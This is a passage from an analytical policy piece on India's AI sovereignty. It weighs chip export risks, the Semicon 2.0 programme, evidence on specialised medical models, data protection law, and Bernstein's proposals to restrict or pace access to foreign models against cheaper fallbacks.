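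A chip embargo would also weaken the fallback that downloaded models provide. Kumar has said India uses a few trillion tokens a day and imports most of them. If the figure is three trillion, the 450 billion that Sarvam runs on DeepSeek V4.1 Flash are 15% of the total. If Washington withdrew every American hosted model and stopped chip exports in the same week, Indian companies could download Kimi K3.1 Pro within hours. But running it for everyone would take several times as many GPUs as Sarvam uses today, and they would have to be in the country already.

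Neither embargo is in force. The main American chip rules, which date from October 2022, require licences for advanced AI chips bound for China and certain other countries. India isn't one of them, and the Diffusion Rule that would have capped its purchases never took effect. Indian data centres can therefore buy Nvidia's newest chips if they can afford them and Nvidia has enough supply.

Washington could change that with a letter. It used the same "is informed" procedure on Nvidia years before using it on Anthropic. In August 2022 Nvidia told investors that the government now required a licence, effective immediately, for sales of its A100 and H100 chips to China and Russia. The public rules followed in October. India could not protect itself by spreading its orders among suppliers, because all the chips the IndiaAI Mission offers come from American companies. Huawei is the main alternative,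 but its chips are still unproven for large training runs and would make India depend on China, with which it has a border dispute.

Foreign software is a smaller worry, at least at first. Most programs for Nvidia's chips rely on CUDA, Nvidia's own software layer, and on PyTorch, an open-source toolkit that began at Meta. Copies already installed in India would keep running, just as a downloaded model does. Without updates, though, they would accumulate security holes and might not run newer models. Nvidia could also quickly withdraw anything it runs as an online service, such as the cloud service on Sarvam's list.

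### What Semicon 2.0 can make

Sridhar Vembu, who founded the Indian software company Zoho, wrote in September 2025 that India's dependence on foreign technology extends beyond applications to operating systems, chips and the factories that make chips. He called for a ten-year national mission to reduce it. Earlier that year, Zoho had shelved its own plan for a $700 million chip business because its board lacked confidence in the technology.

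The government is putting far more money into chips than into models. On 15 July 2026 the cabinet approved Semicon 2.0 with a budget of 1.27 lakh crore rupees (about $14 billion), according to Business Today's *Cabinet approves Semicon 2.0 with budget outlay of ₹1.27 lakh crore* (2026). That is 12 times the IndiaAI Mission's budget. The government said the programme would support economic growth, make supply chains more resilient and help India lead in critical industries.

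Semicon 2.0 will not give India its own version of the H100 in the near future. Engineers label each generation of chipmaking in nanometres (nm), and a smaller number means that more circuits fit on a chip. The large factory that Tata Electronics and a Taiwanese partner are building at Dholera in Gujarat, under India's first semiconductor programme, is meant to make chips at 28 nm and above. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes the H100 with a 4 nm-class process, several generations later. TSMC needs machines that only ASML of the Netherlands sells, and Nvidia adds stacks of fast memory that come mainly from South Korea. TSMC spent about $41 billion on plant and equipment in 2025, roughly three times the total Semicon 2.0 budget. China has spent much more than India, over a longer period, and still can't match TSMC.

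A 28 nm factory can make some kinds of AI chips. Google used a 28 nm process for its first AI chip, which it began using for inference in 2015. That chip could do 92 trillion simple operations a second, while the H100 can do about 2,000 trillion and moves data to and from memory about 100 times as fast. In an emergency India could build something similar to run small models such as Dhīr. Training a large model would be impractical because it would take too many of these chips and too much electricity.

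Semicon 2.0 can help more with smaller parts of the problem. Servers contain dozens of ordinary chips that control power, cooling and storage, and factories like the one at Dholera can make many of these. Indian engineers already design chips for foreign companies, so an Indian firm could design its own inference chip and pay TSMC to manufacture it. That would reduce spending on Nvidia chips but give little protection from US restrictions, because TSMC relies on American tools and has to follow American export rules.

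Vembu is right that each layer depends on the one below it, but independence costs far more at the lower layers. The final training run for a competitive model costs tens of millions of dollars, while a modern chip industry costs hundreds of billions and takes decades to build. Stockpiling chips is a cheaper form of protection. At an assumed $40,000 per chip, another 15,000 GPUs would cost $600 million, about 4% of the Semicon 2.0 budget. They would be out of date within about five years, but until then no foreign government could stop them from working.

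The table compares the courses under each kind of cut-off. No country has yet fully achieved the last course, though China has come closest.

| Course | US withdraws hosted models | Foreign companies stop publishing weights | US stops chip exports | Foreign software updates stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rent an American hosted model | Service stops at once | No effect | Little effect if the model runs abroad | Little effect |
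| Run a foreign open-weight model in India | Keeps working | Keeps working but falls further behind each month | Keeps working, but hosts can't add many users | Keeps working, with growing security risks |
| Build an Indian model on imported chips | Keeps working | Keeps working, but its developers lose models to learn from | Keeps working, but a larger successor is hard to train | Keeps working, with growing security risks |
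| Build an Indian model on Indian chips and software | Keeps working | Keeps working, but its developers lose models to learn from | Keeps working and can expand, if India can also make or import the chip-making machines | No effect |

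## Whether Bernstein's remedies would work

Bernstein wants Indian companies to build specialised models from Indian data, and it wants the government to give those companies a market by restricting foreign models. India could train a good medical model without restricting anyone's access to ChatGPT, and such restrictions would not guarantee a good Indian model.

### Three ways to make a medical model

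Suppose the Pune hospital belongs to a chain that wants a model to draft discharge letters and answer doctors' questions.

The chain could train a model from scratch, starting with random parameters. The training data would mix medical text with a great deal of general text, because discharge letters alone teach a model little about arithmetic or everyday life. The chain would pay for the whole training run.

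It could instead download an open-weight model and keep training it. Developers usually continue pretraining the model on medical text, then fine-tune it on examples of good letters and answers. *Can Continual Pre-training Bridge the Performance Gap* (2026) gives the example of BioMistral, whose developers further trained a Mistral model on PubMed Central, a free archive of biomedical papers. A model can lose some of its earlier knowledge during this process, so developers often mix in general text.

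Further training needs very little computing. Ten million discharge letters of 1,000 tokens each come to 10 billion tokens. By the usual rule, training Sarvam 105B on them would take

6 × 10.3 billion × 10 billion ≈ 6 × 10^20 operations,

or about 500 GPU-hours at the speed of DeepSeek's chips. At $2 an hour that is $1,000, compared with about $1.2 million for the model's original pretraining. The chain would spend far more on experiments and on doctors to write and check the examples.

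The chain could instead leave the parameters unchanged and give a general model documents to read, which is called retrieval-augmented generation. Software splits the hospital's guidelines and records into passages and converts each passage into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. When a doctor asks a question, the software converts it the same way, finds the passages with the closest numbers and adds those passages to the request. If the rules on fasting before a blood test change, the hospital only has to replace a file.

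| Method | What the chain owns | If the foreign maker withdraws its model |
|---|---|---|
| Train from scratch | The whole model | No effect |
| Train a foreign open-weight model further | Its copy and its own changes | Keeps working, but may never get a better base |
| Give documents to a foreign hosted model | The documents and search software | Stops until the chain connects another model |
| Give documents to an open-weight model in India | The documents, search software and its copy | Keeps working, but may never get a better base |

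The chain's dependence comes mostly from the underlying model. If it trained Sarvam 105B on its letters, it would have a medical model with no foreign maker. In Outlook Business's paraphrase, Bernstein recommends models "trained on proprietary datasets" as a more resilient path. That description also fits a Chinese model with extra medical training, which is no more resilient than the original.

### Bloomberg's model and GPT-4

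Bloomberg, the American financial data company, had the sort of archive Bernstein has in mind, with financial documents its analysts had collected over forty years. *BloombergGPT* (Wu, İrsoy and colleagues, 2023) describes how the company used them to train a 50-billion-parameter model from scratch. Bloomberg assembled 363 billion tokens of financial text and 345 billion of general text, and trained the model on 569 billion of those tokens.

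Bloomberg's own news and analysis came to only 5 billion tokens, or 0.7% of the collection, while web pages from sites it had identified as financially relevant made up 42%. Much of the company's advantage therefore came from choosing and cleaning documents that others could also have obtained.

BloombergGPT beat the other models in Bloomberg's tests by wide margins on financial tasks and did about as well or better on general ones. But OpenAI had released GPT-4 about two weeks before Bloomberg's paper appeared. Later in 2023, researchers from Queen's University in Canada and J.P. Morgan found that GPT-4, a general model, beat BloombergGPT on most of the financial tests they compared.

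Scale probably explains much of the result. BloombergGPT's training took about 1.7 × 10^23 operations, and GPT-4's probably took around 100 times as many. *FinGPT* (2023) estimated that training BloombergGPT took 0.65 million GPU-hours and cost $2.67 million, and noted that financial models go out of date quickly and are expensive to retrain. A company could instead have used GPT-4 with document search over the same archive, and kept the archive current by adding each day's files.

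Bernstein had itself cited evidence of this kind nine months before it recommended that India specialise. According to Outlook Business, Bernstein's September 2025 note described experiments in which general models rivalled specialist ones when given a sector's data and suitable prompts. Bernstein used these experiments to warn that a dominant foundation model could displace companies that specialise in one industry.

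### Medical models in 2025 and 2026

The best evidence on whether specialisation still helps comes from medicine. In *Medmarks*, Warner, Grandhi and colleagues (2026) tested 61 models, including six with special medical training, on 30 medical benchmarks. The win rates below show roughly how often a model beat the others. A computer could check answers to the verifiable tasks, such as multiple-choice questions and medical calculations, while other AI models graded the open-ended ones.

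| Model | Type | Win rate, verifiable tasks | Win rate, open-ended tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | General, hosted | 0.663 | 0.471 |
| GPT-5.2 | General, hosted | 0.624 | 0.639 |
| Qwen3 235B Thinking | General, open-weight | 0.603 | 0.516 |
| Baichuan M3 235B | Medical, open-weight | 0.598 | 0.568 |
| gpt-oss-120B | General, open-weight | 0.587 | 0.551 |

Baichuan, a Chinese company, appears to have built M3 on Qwen3 235B, so comparing those two rows gives a rough idea of what medical training adds. The training made almost no difference on the verifiable tasks. On the open-ended ones, it closed about two-fifths of the gap between Qwen3 and GPT-5.2, which scored highest.

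Smaller models gained more from medical training. Baichuan's M2, with 32 billion parameters, beat much larger general models, including GLM-4.5-Air, the Chinese model that Sarvam chose to compare with its own 105B model. Warner and colleagues found that medical training improved models on nearly every benchmark.

*Evaluating Multi-Turn Multimodal Diagnostic Reasoning on Challenging Real-World Clinical Cases* (2026) shows the effect of size more directly by comparing Google's Gemma models with MedGemma, their medical versions. At four billion parameters, MedGemma was better in most specialties, and its accuracy score was 0.241 higher in kidney medicine and 0.174 higher in emergency medicine. At 27 billion, it was better in some specialties but had no advantage in kidney medicine, neurology or radiology, probably because the larger general model had already learned much of the medicine from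 its ordinary training data.

Other comparisons found less benefit. *MedLoCoMo* (2026) tested models on long patient records, including questions whose answers require evidence from several hospital stays. The medical models didn't consistently beat the best general ones. The 27-billion-parameter MedGemma scored highest overall among the medical models, mostly because it was good at declining questions that the records couldn't answer. It was still weak at combining evidence from different stays. *CareMedEval dataset* (2025) asked models to judge the quality of biomedical research papers. Several general models did better than their medical versions, though only one difference was statistically significant.

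These are all benchmark tests, and *Small Language Models for Emergency Departments Decision Support* (2025) found no conclusive evidence that medical models consistently do better in day-to-day practice. The comparisons don't quite test Bernstein's proposal, because none of them used a model trained on an Indian hospital chain's own records. Such a model might learn which drugs Indian pharmacies stock, or how doctors in Pune abbreviate their notes. A general model could find some of this through document search, but nobody has published a comparison of the two on Indian records.

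The case for specialisation is stronger where the data isn't text. In *Why Specialist Models Still Matter*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026) combined general language models with smaller models built for particular kinds of medical data, and called in a doctor when the system was too uncertain. The combination beat either type of model alone on three clinical tasks. An Indian healthcare chain with millions of scans could build a specialist model, sell it abroad, and let customers choose the language model that writes the report.

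The same may be true of Bernstein's other sectors. A factory's proprietary data is mostly machine readings, and Srinivasan points out that much of India's near-term gain could come from older methods that forecast demand, spot faulty parts or predict machine failures. These methods don't need a large language model. A defence ministry can't send secret documents to a foreign company, so it needs a model on its own machines even if a hosted one is better. Training a small model on medical or military data can then help make up part of the difference.

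A specialised model is a sensible fallback for a hospital or an air force, but would do little for the IT companies that have the most to lose from a lag. Because they work for banks, retailers and airlines, they need a model that is good at programming in general.

### Who holds Indian data

The first remedy also assumes that Indian companies hold data they can use. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) finds that global technology companies own the platforms that hold the vast majority of Indians' digital data. Palit and Kaur write that public data is scattered across departments and badly organised. India also has few companies that prepare data for training. It has 2% of the world's start-ups in this business, compared with 40% in the United States, according to World Bank figures cited in Economic Survey 2025-26.

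Hospitals, banks and factories hold large private collections of data, but having a patient's record doesn't give a hospital the right to train a model on it. The Digital Personal Data Protection Act of 2023 covers digital data about identifiable people. In most cases an organisation needs a person's consent for a specified purpose, and a patient who agrees to an operation hasn't agreed to help train a commercial model. The Act exempts some research, but it is unclear how far the exemption would cover a company's medical model. The government issued detailed rules in November 2025 and gave organisations up to 18 months to meet the main requirements.

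A hospital can avoid these limits by removing everything that identifies the patient. That is harder than deleting names, because a rare disease, a village and a date of admission may together identify someone. The hospital also has to do this work before anyone knows whether the resulting model will be any good, which may deter a cautious board.

The Act lets organisations send personal data out of India unless the government has restricted the destination. The main exception for business data is a 2018 Reserve Bank rule that requires payment companies to store their data only in India. Yet Google Pay and PhonePe, which the American retailer Walmart controls, have continued to handle most UPI payments, and the rule gave Indian AI developers no right to use the stored data.

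### Three sets of proposals

Bernstein's proposals for the market have changed from one document to the next. The first, "OpenAI, Perplexity's India push a wake-up call for Indian AI", was dated 4 September 2025, according to Lokmat Times' *Bernstein cautions Indian digital creators on possible re-entry of Chinese firms*. The United States then had a 50% tariff on Indian exports, and American companies were offering Indians their chatbots cheaply or free. The note called for rules that keep data in India (data localisation) and for onshore data centres. It also proposed that the state reserve important AI development and purchases for Indian companies, and that certain AI operations have at least 51% Indian public ownership or widely held shares.

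The 23 April 2026 letter to Prime Minister Narendra Modi covered AI along with farming, energy, railways and tax. According to Moneylife, it asked India to support domestic foundation models and computing capacity, and to require global AI companies to list in India and share half the value with the public.

The June proposals are less well documented. The phrase "restrict or pace access" appears only in JGU's second-hand summary. Das, Outlook Business and the IANS story *India Must Build Its Own AI Models to Avoid Foreign Dependence* (2026) report the specialised models but none of the market measures. The phrase is probably Bernstein's own, since JGU puts it in quotation marks and it fits what Bernstein had proposed the previous September. However, JGU paraphrases the comparison with China's Great Firewall and adds its own explanation, so Bernstein may have meant something milder.

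| Proposal | Date | Protection if Washington withdraws a model | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep data in India | September 2025 | None | Extra storage and compliance |
| Reserve state purchases for Indian companies | September 2025 | Good for public services, if they use Indian models | Weaker or dearer services at first |
| Require 51% Indian ownership | September 2025 | Little, unless the Indian owners control the model | Foreign companies may leave |
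| Require a listing and share half the value | April 2026 | None | Foreign companies may leave or launch later |
| Have foreign companies run AI systems in India | June 2026 | Little, since the June order also covered transfers within other countries | Some duplicated data centres |
| Restrict or pace access | June 2026 | Some, because fewer users would depend on the model | A lag for Indian users |

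Most of these measures affect who earns money from AI, and would not have helped a customer who lost access to Fable 5 in June. The clearest example is ownership, since shares in a foreign developer's Indian subsidiary wouldn't normally include the weights of the developer's models, and the American parent would still have to obey American export controls.

The listing proposal might also raise less than Bernstein suggests. Indians were spending about 175 crore rupees a quarter on the Claude and ChatGPT apps in the spring of 2026, or roughly $76 million a year. If an Indian subsidiary with that revenue were worth ten times its sales, half of it would be worth $380 million, or about 26 cents for each Indian. Sales to businesses would increase the total, perhaps by a lot. If Bernstein meant half the value of the whole parent company, it is hard to see why any company would agree.

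India has tried ownership rules before. A 1973 law required most foreign companies to reduce their stakes in their Indian businesses to 40%, and IBM left in 1978 instead of complying. Indian companies such as HCL and Wipro filled the gap with their own computers. This partly supports Bernstein's argument, because both companies gained experience and survived. But their machines never became a major export, and the companies grew large by selling services that ran on imported technology.

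Bernstein's view of data centres also changed. In 2025 it said, in remarks quoted by Slashdot, "Anyone, we repeat anyone, can build a data center", and it treated the American building boom as the start of American dominance. In June it apparently wanted foreign companies to build and run AI systems in India. Foreign companies were already planning to invest there. Palit and Kaur list $15 billion from Google, $35 billion from Amazon and $17.5 billion from Microsoft, though the Amazon and Microsoft figures also cover other work.

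### The case for protection

The economic case for holding foreign models back is the old infant-industry argument. A new producer has high costs because it hasn't yet learned the work. If an established foreign rival can always sell something better for less, the newcomer never gets enough customers to learn from. Temporary protection gives it those customers. John Stuart Mill added that the industry must eventually survive without help, and the economist Charles Bastable later added that its gains must exceed what protection cost everyone else.

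AI fits the argument in some ways. Developers learn from their users, and no Indian start-up could afford to match Perplexity's free year for Airtel customers. Sarvam's engineers also need more practice building large models, and the company is unlikely to keep funding that work if its customers all prefer DeepSeek.

Bernstein cites China as its example. The Chinese government blocked Facebook in 2009, and Google moved its Chinese search service out of the mainland in 2010. Baidu, Alibaba and Tencent, where many of China's AI engineers trained, grew with little American competition. This protection had lasted about fifteen years when DeepSeek released V3.

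But China did much more than keep foreign companies out. Palit and Kaur describe a state programme that pooled scarce chips, brought laboratories and companies together to train foundation models, and kept up links with researchers abroad. Peng Cheng Laboratory in Shenzhen, for example, worked with Huawei on a network that shares computing power between centres with different kinds of chips. Chinese companies also competed fiercely with one another, read American research and bought American chips when they could. A firewall might well be the least useful part of this for India to copy, although it would be the easiest.

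India's ban on TikTok is a warning, since the Indian substitutes failed and many users moved to Instagram. Bernstein and its critics draw opposite lessons from the ban. Palit and Kaur conclude that barriers that attract factories might not work for language models. They also mention an earlier disappointment, the state-owned Semiconductor Complex, founded in 1976. Bernstein could answer that India shut out a Chinese company but left the market open to an American one. The ban therefore can't show how Indian apps would have done without foreign competition, though it does show that removing a leading foreign product doesn't by itself produce a good Indian one.

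Open-weight models create a problem that China's internet companies didn't face. If India limited ChatGPT and Claude, Indian companies could immediately download Kimi K3.1 Pro, and Sarvam's 105B would lose customers to Kimi instead of OpenAI. To protect Indian foundation models fully, the government would have to restrict downloads too, but India would then lose its best fallback in a cut-off.

### What pacing access would cost

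Bernstein fears that Washington might leave Indian firms one or two generations behind. If the Indian government "paced" access by holding back each new foreign model for six months, it would impose a similar lag itself, every year instead of only in a crisis. On METR's trend, a model that is six months older can handle tasks about a third as long.

A small loss in software exports would exceed what India spends on models. India exported $221.4 billion of software services in the year to March 2026, according to Reserve Bank figures cited in *Can India shake off the label of being 'shorted by AI'?* (Lan, 2026), a commentary in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times. If pacing reduced those exports by 1%, India would lose $2.2 billion a year, which is nearly twice the IndiaAI Mission's five-year budget and enough to pay for more than 30 laboratories on DeepSeek's scale. To pass Bastable's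 test, Indian models would later have to earn back that loss and the losses of every other user.

The government could exempt exporters, but many companies use the same engineers and tools for Indian and foreign clients. An exemption would also leave Indian banks and start-ups with worse software than their suppliers used for customers abroad. The Pune hospital's appointment chatbot would be affected much less.

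Washington might also respond. Jaspreet Bindra, co-founder of the company AI&Beyond, told Gupta that the United States could see widespread use of Chinese models in India as a geopolitical signal. Limits on American models would be a much clearer signal, and India would impose them while asking Washington for access to Mythos 5.

State purchasing is a better way to give Indian developers customers. The government already pays for services in many languages, an area where Sarvam seems to have an advantage. A contract worth 500 crore rupees a year would be 11 times Sarvam's revenue in the year to March 2026. Companies could still use whatever model they liked, and taxpayers would see the cost in the budget. Officials might keep buying a poor model because it is Indian, so the contracts should depend on independent tests and be open to several developers.

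Competition law could deal with free subscriptions more directly than a firewall could. If the regulator found that a company was giving away its chatbot to drive out Indian rivals, it could stop the free offer and leave paid access alone. Students would lose free access, but software companies wouldn't fall behind.

### Small models, stages and fallbacks

Economic Survey 2025-26, published in January 2026 before the June order, recommends small models rather than frontier ones. Hospitals, farms and local governments could run them on phones and ordinary computers. Its examples, already in use, include thermal imaging that screens for breast cancer in southern India and a network that helps 1.8 million farmers reach markets and compare prices. The state would organise public data, provide a shared library of code and invest as a shareholder, as it did with UPI and Aadhaar.

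This costs little and would bring AI to people whom Bernstein's argument hardly mentions. It also relies heavily on open models, and the Survey doesn't explain what India should do if foreign companies stop publishing them. A model on a farmer's phone doesn't help an IT company that needs to rewrite a bank's software. The Survey concedes in a footnote that work on frontier models produces valuable knowledge. Elsewhere it urges India to recruit people who have trained large models, because much of what they know isn't written down. A frontier project would give those people a reason to come to India.

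The Survey proposes pacing AI adoption through an AI Economic Council, which could sort uses of AI into "deploy now", "pilot" and "defer", depending partly on whether workers and training schemes are ready. This would slow the spread of both Indian and foreign AI to protect jobs, whereas Bernstein wants to slow only foreign AI, to protect Indian developers.

The Survey's data proposal is more careful than Bernstein's. Large companies could process Indian data abroad but would keep an up-to-date copy in India for regulators to inspect. Those that earn a lot from Indian data would choose how to contribute in return, for example by training models locally, paying for research, or sharing data and chips. The state would give companies that comply access to public contracts and government data. This would help Indian developers more than a rule about where servers are located, but keeping a second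 copy of sensitive records would create another target for thieves.

Small models are attractive because they are cheap and private, and they can be worth building even while large ones keep improving. Open Magazine's *The Next AI Wave* recommends them for a less sound reason, that large language models have reached a plateau, but METR's measurements suggest otherwise.

Palit and Kaur, who work at the Institute of South Asian Studies in Singapore, would prefer India to start with small and medium models, expand its computing and data, and keep a large sovereign model as a long-term option. Their example is Singapore's Sea-Lion, which covers 13 languages, including Tamil. The Indonesian technology company GoTo has adopted it. Sea-Lion's developers further trained existing models because starting from scratch cost too much. They have since built on models from Meta, Google and Alibaba, so they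 aren't tied to one supplier.

India has more money and far more engineers than Singapore, so it could follow the same course faster. Its teams would learn a good deal from continued training, though less than from full pretraining, where many of the expensive failures happen. Sarvam has already gone further by training its 105B model from scratch. Palit and Kaur also want incentives to bring AI specialists into Indian projects from the Indian offices of foreign companies, which employ most of the country's best specialists. That would directly address the shortage of experienced people.

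Srinivasan's condition that nobody can switch India off covers price and licence changes as well as embargoes. India would own enough of each layer to keep hospitals and courts running through any of these events. He wants India to have, by 2030, at least two credible sovereign models, a thriving export industry in AI services and tested fallback systems for critical services.

The last of these is probably the cheapest protection proposed. Once a year, the Pune hospital could disconnect its usual model for a day and run the chatbot on a downloaded one. It would find out which Marathi answers got worse and could fix them before an emergency. A regulator could require banks and telecoms companies to do the same. Fallbacks wouldn't stop foreign companies taking a larger share of the profits from AI, and they would need replacing as models improved. But they address Bernstein's fear of a sudden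 blackout without making anyone use an inferior model in the meantime.

Some business leaders would still put applications first, including Nandan Nilekani and N. Chandrasekaran, the chairman of Tata Sons, which controls TCS, according to Outlook Business. Their position is compatible with tested fallback models, since an application that can switch between models is worth more to a cautious customer.

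### What the government has adopted

The IndiaAI Mission already included building both general and specialised Indian models, as Bernstein advised. After the June order, Kumar reported in *Govt To Double Down On Indigenous AI Infra Development* that the government had begun work on a strategy for domestically controlled AI infrastructure. Gupta reported that the IT ministry was speeding up work on Indian frontier models while continuing to negotiate for Anthropic's models.

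The government has been much less willing to keep foreign companies out. The Survey records that India has generally chosen to avoid strict localisation rules, and its own proposal for copies of data is advice from the finance ministry's economists, not law. The government has pressed Anthropic to host models in India, which resembles Bernstein's June proposal, and it may give preference to Indian models in critical sectors. Neither measure would stop an ordinary company from buying the newest American model.

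Tax policy favours foreign investment. Rhodium Group's *Hyperscaler Heaven* attributes India's data-centre boom to a 20-year tax holiday and state government concessions on land, power and duties. It also finds that India's domestic computing capacity is severely underused, even at subsidised rates. If so, more data centres won't help Indian models much until more Indian teams know how to use them.
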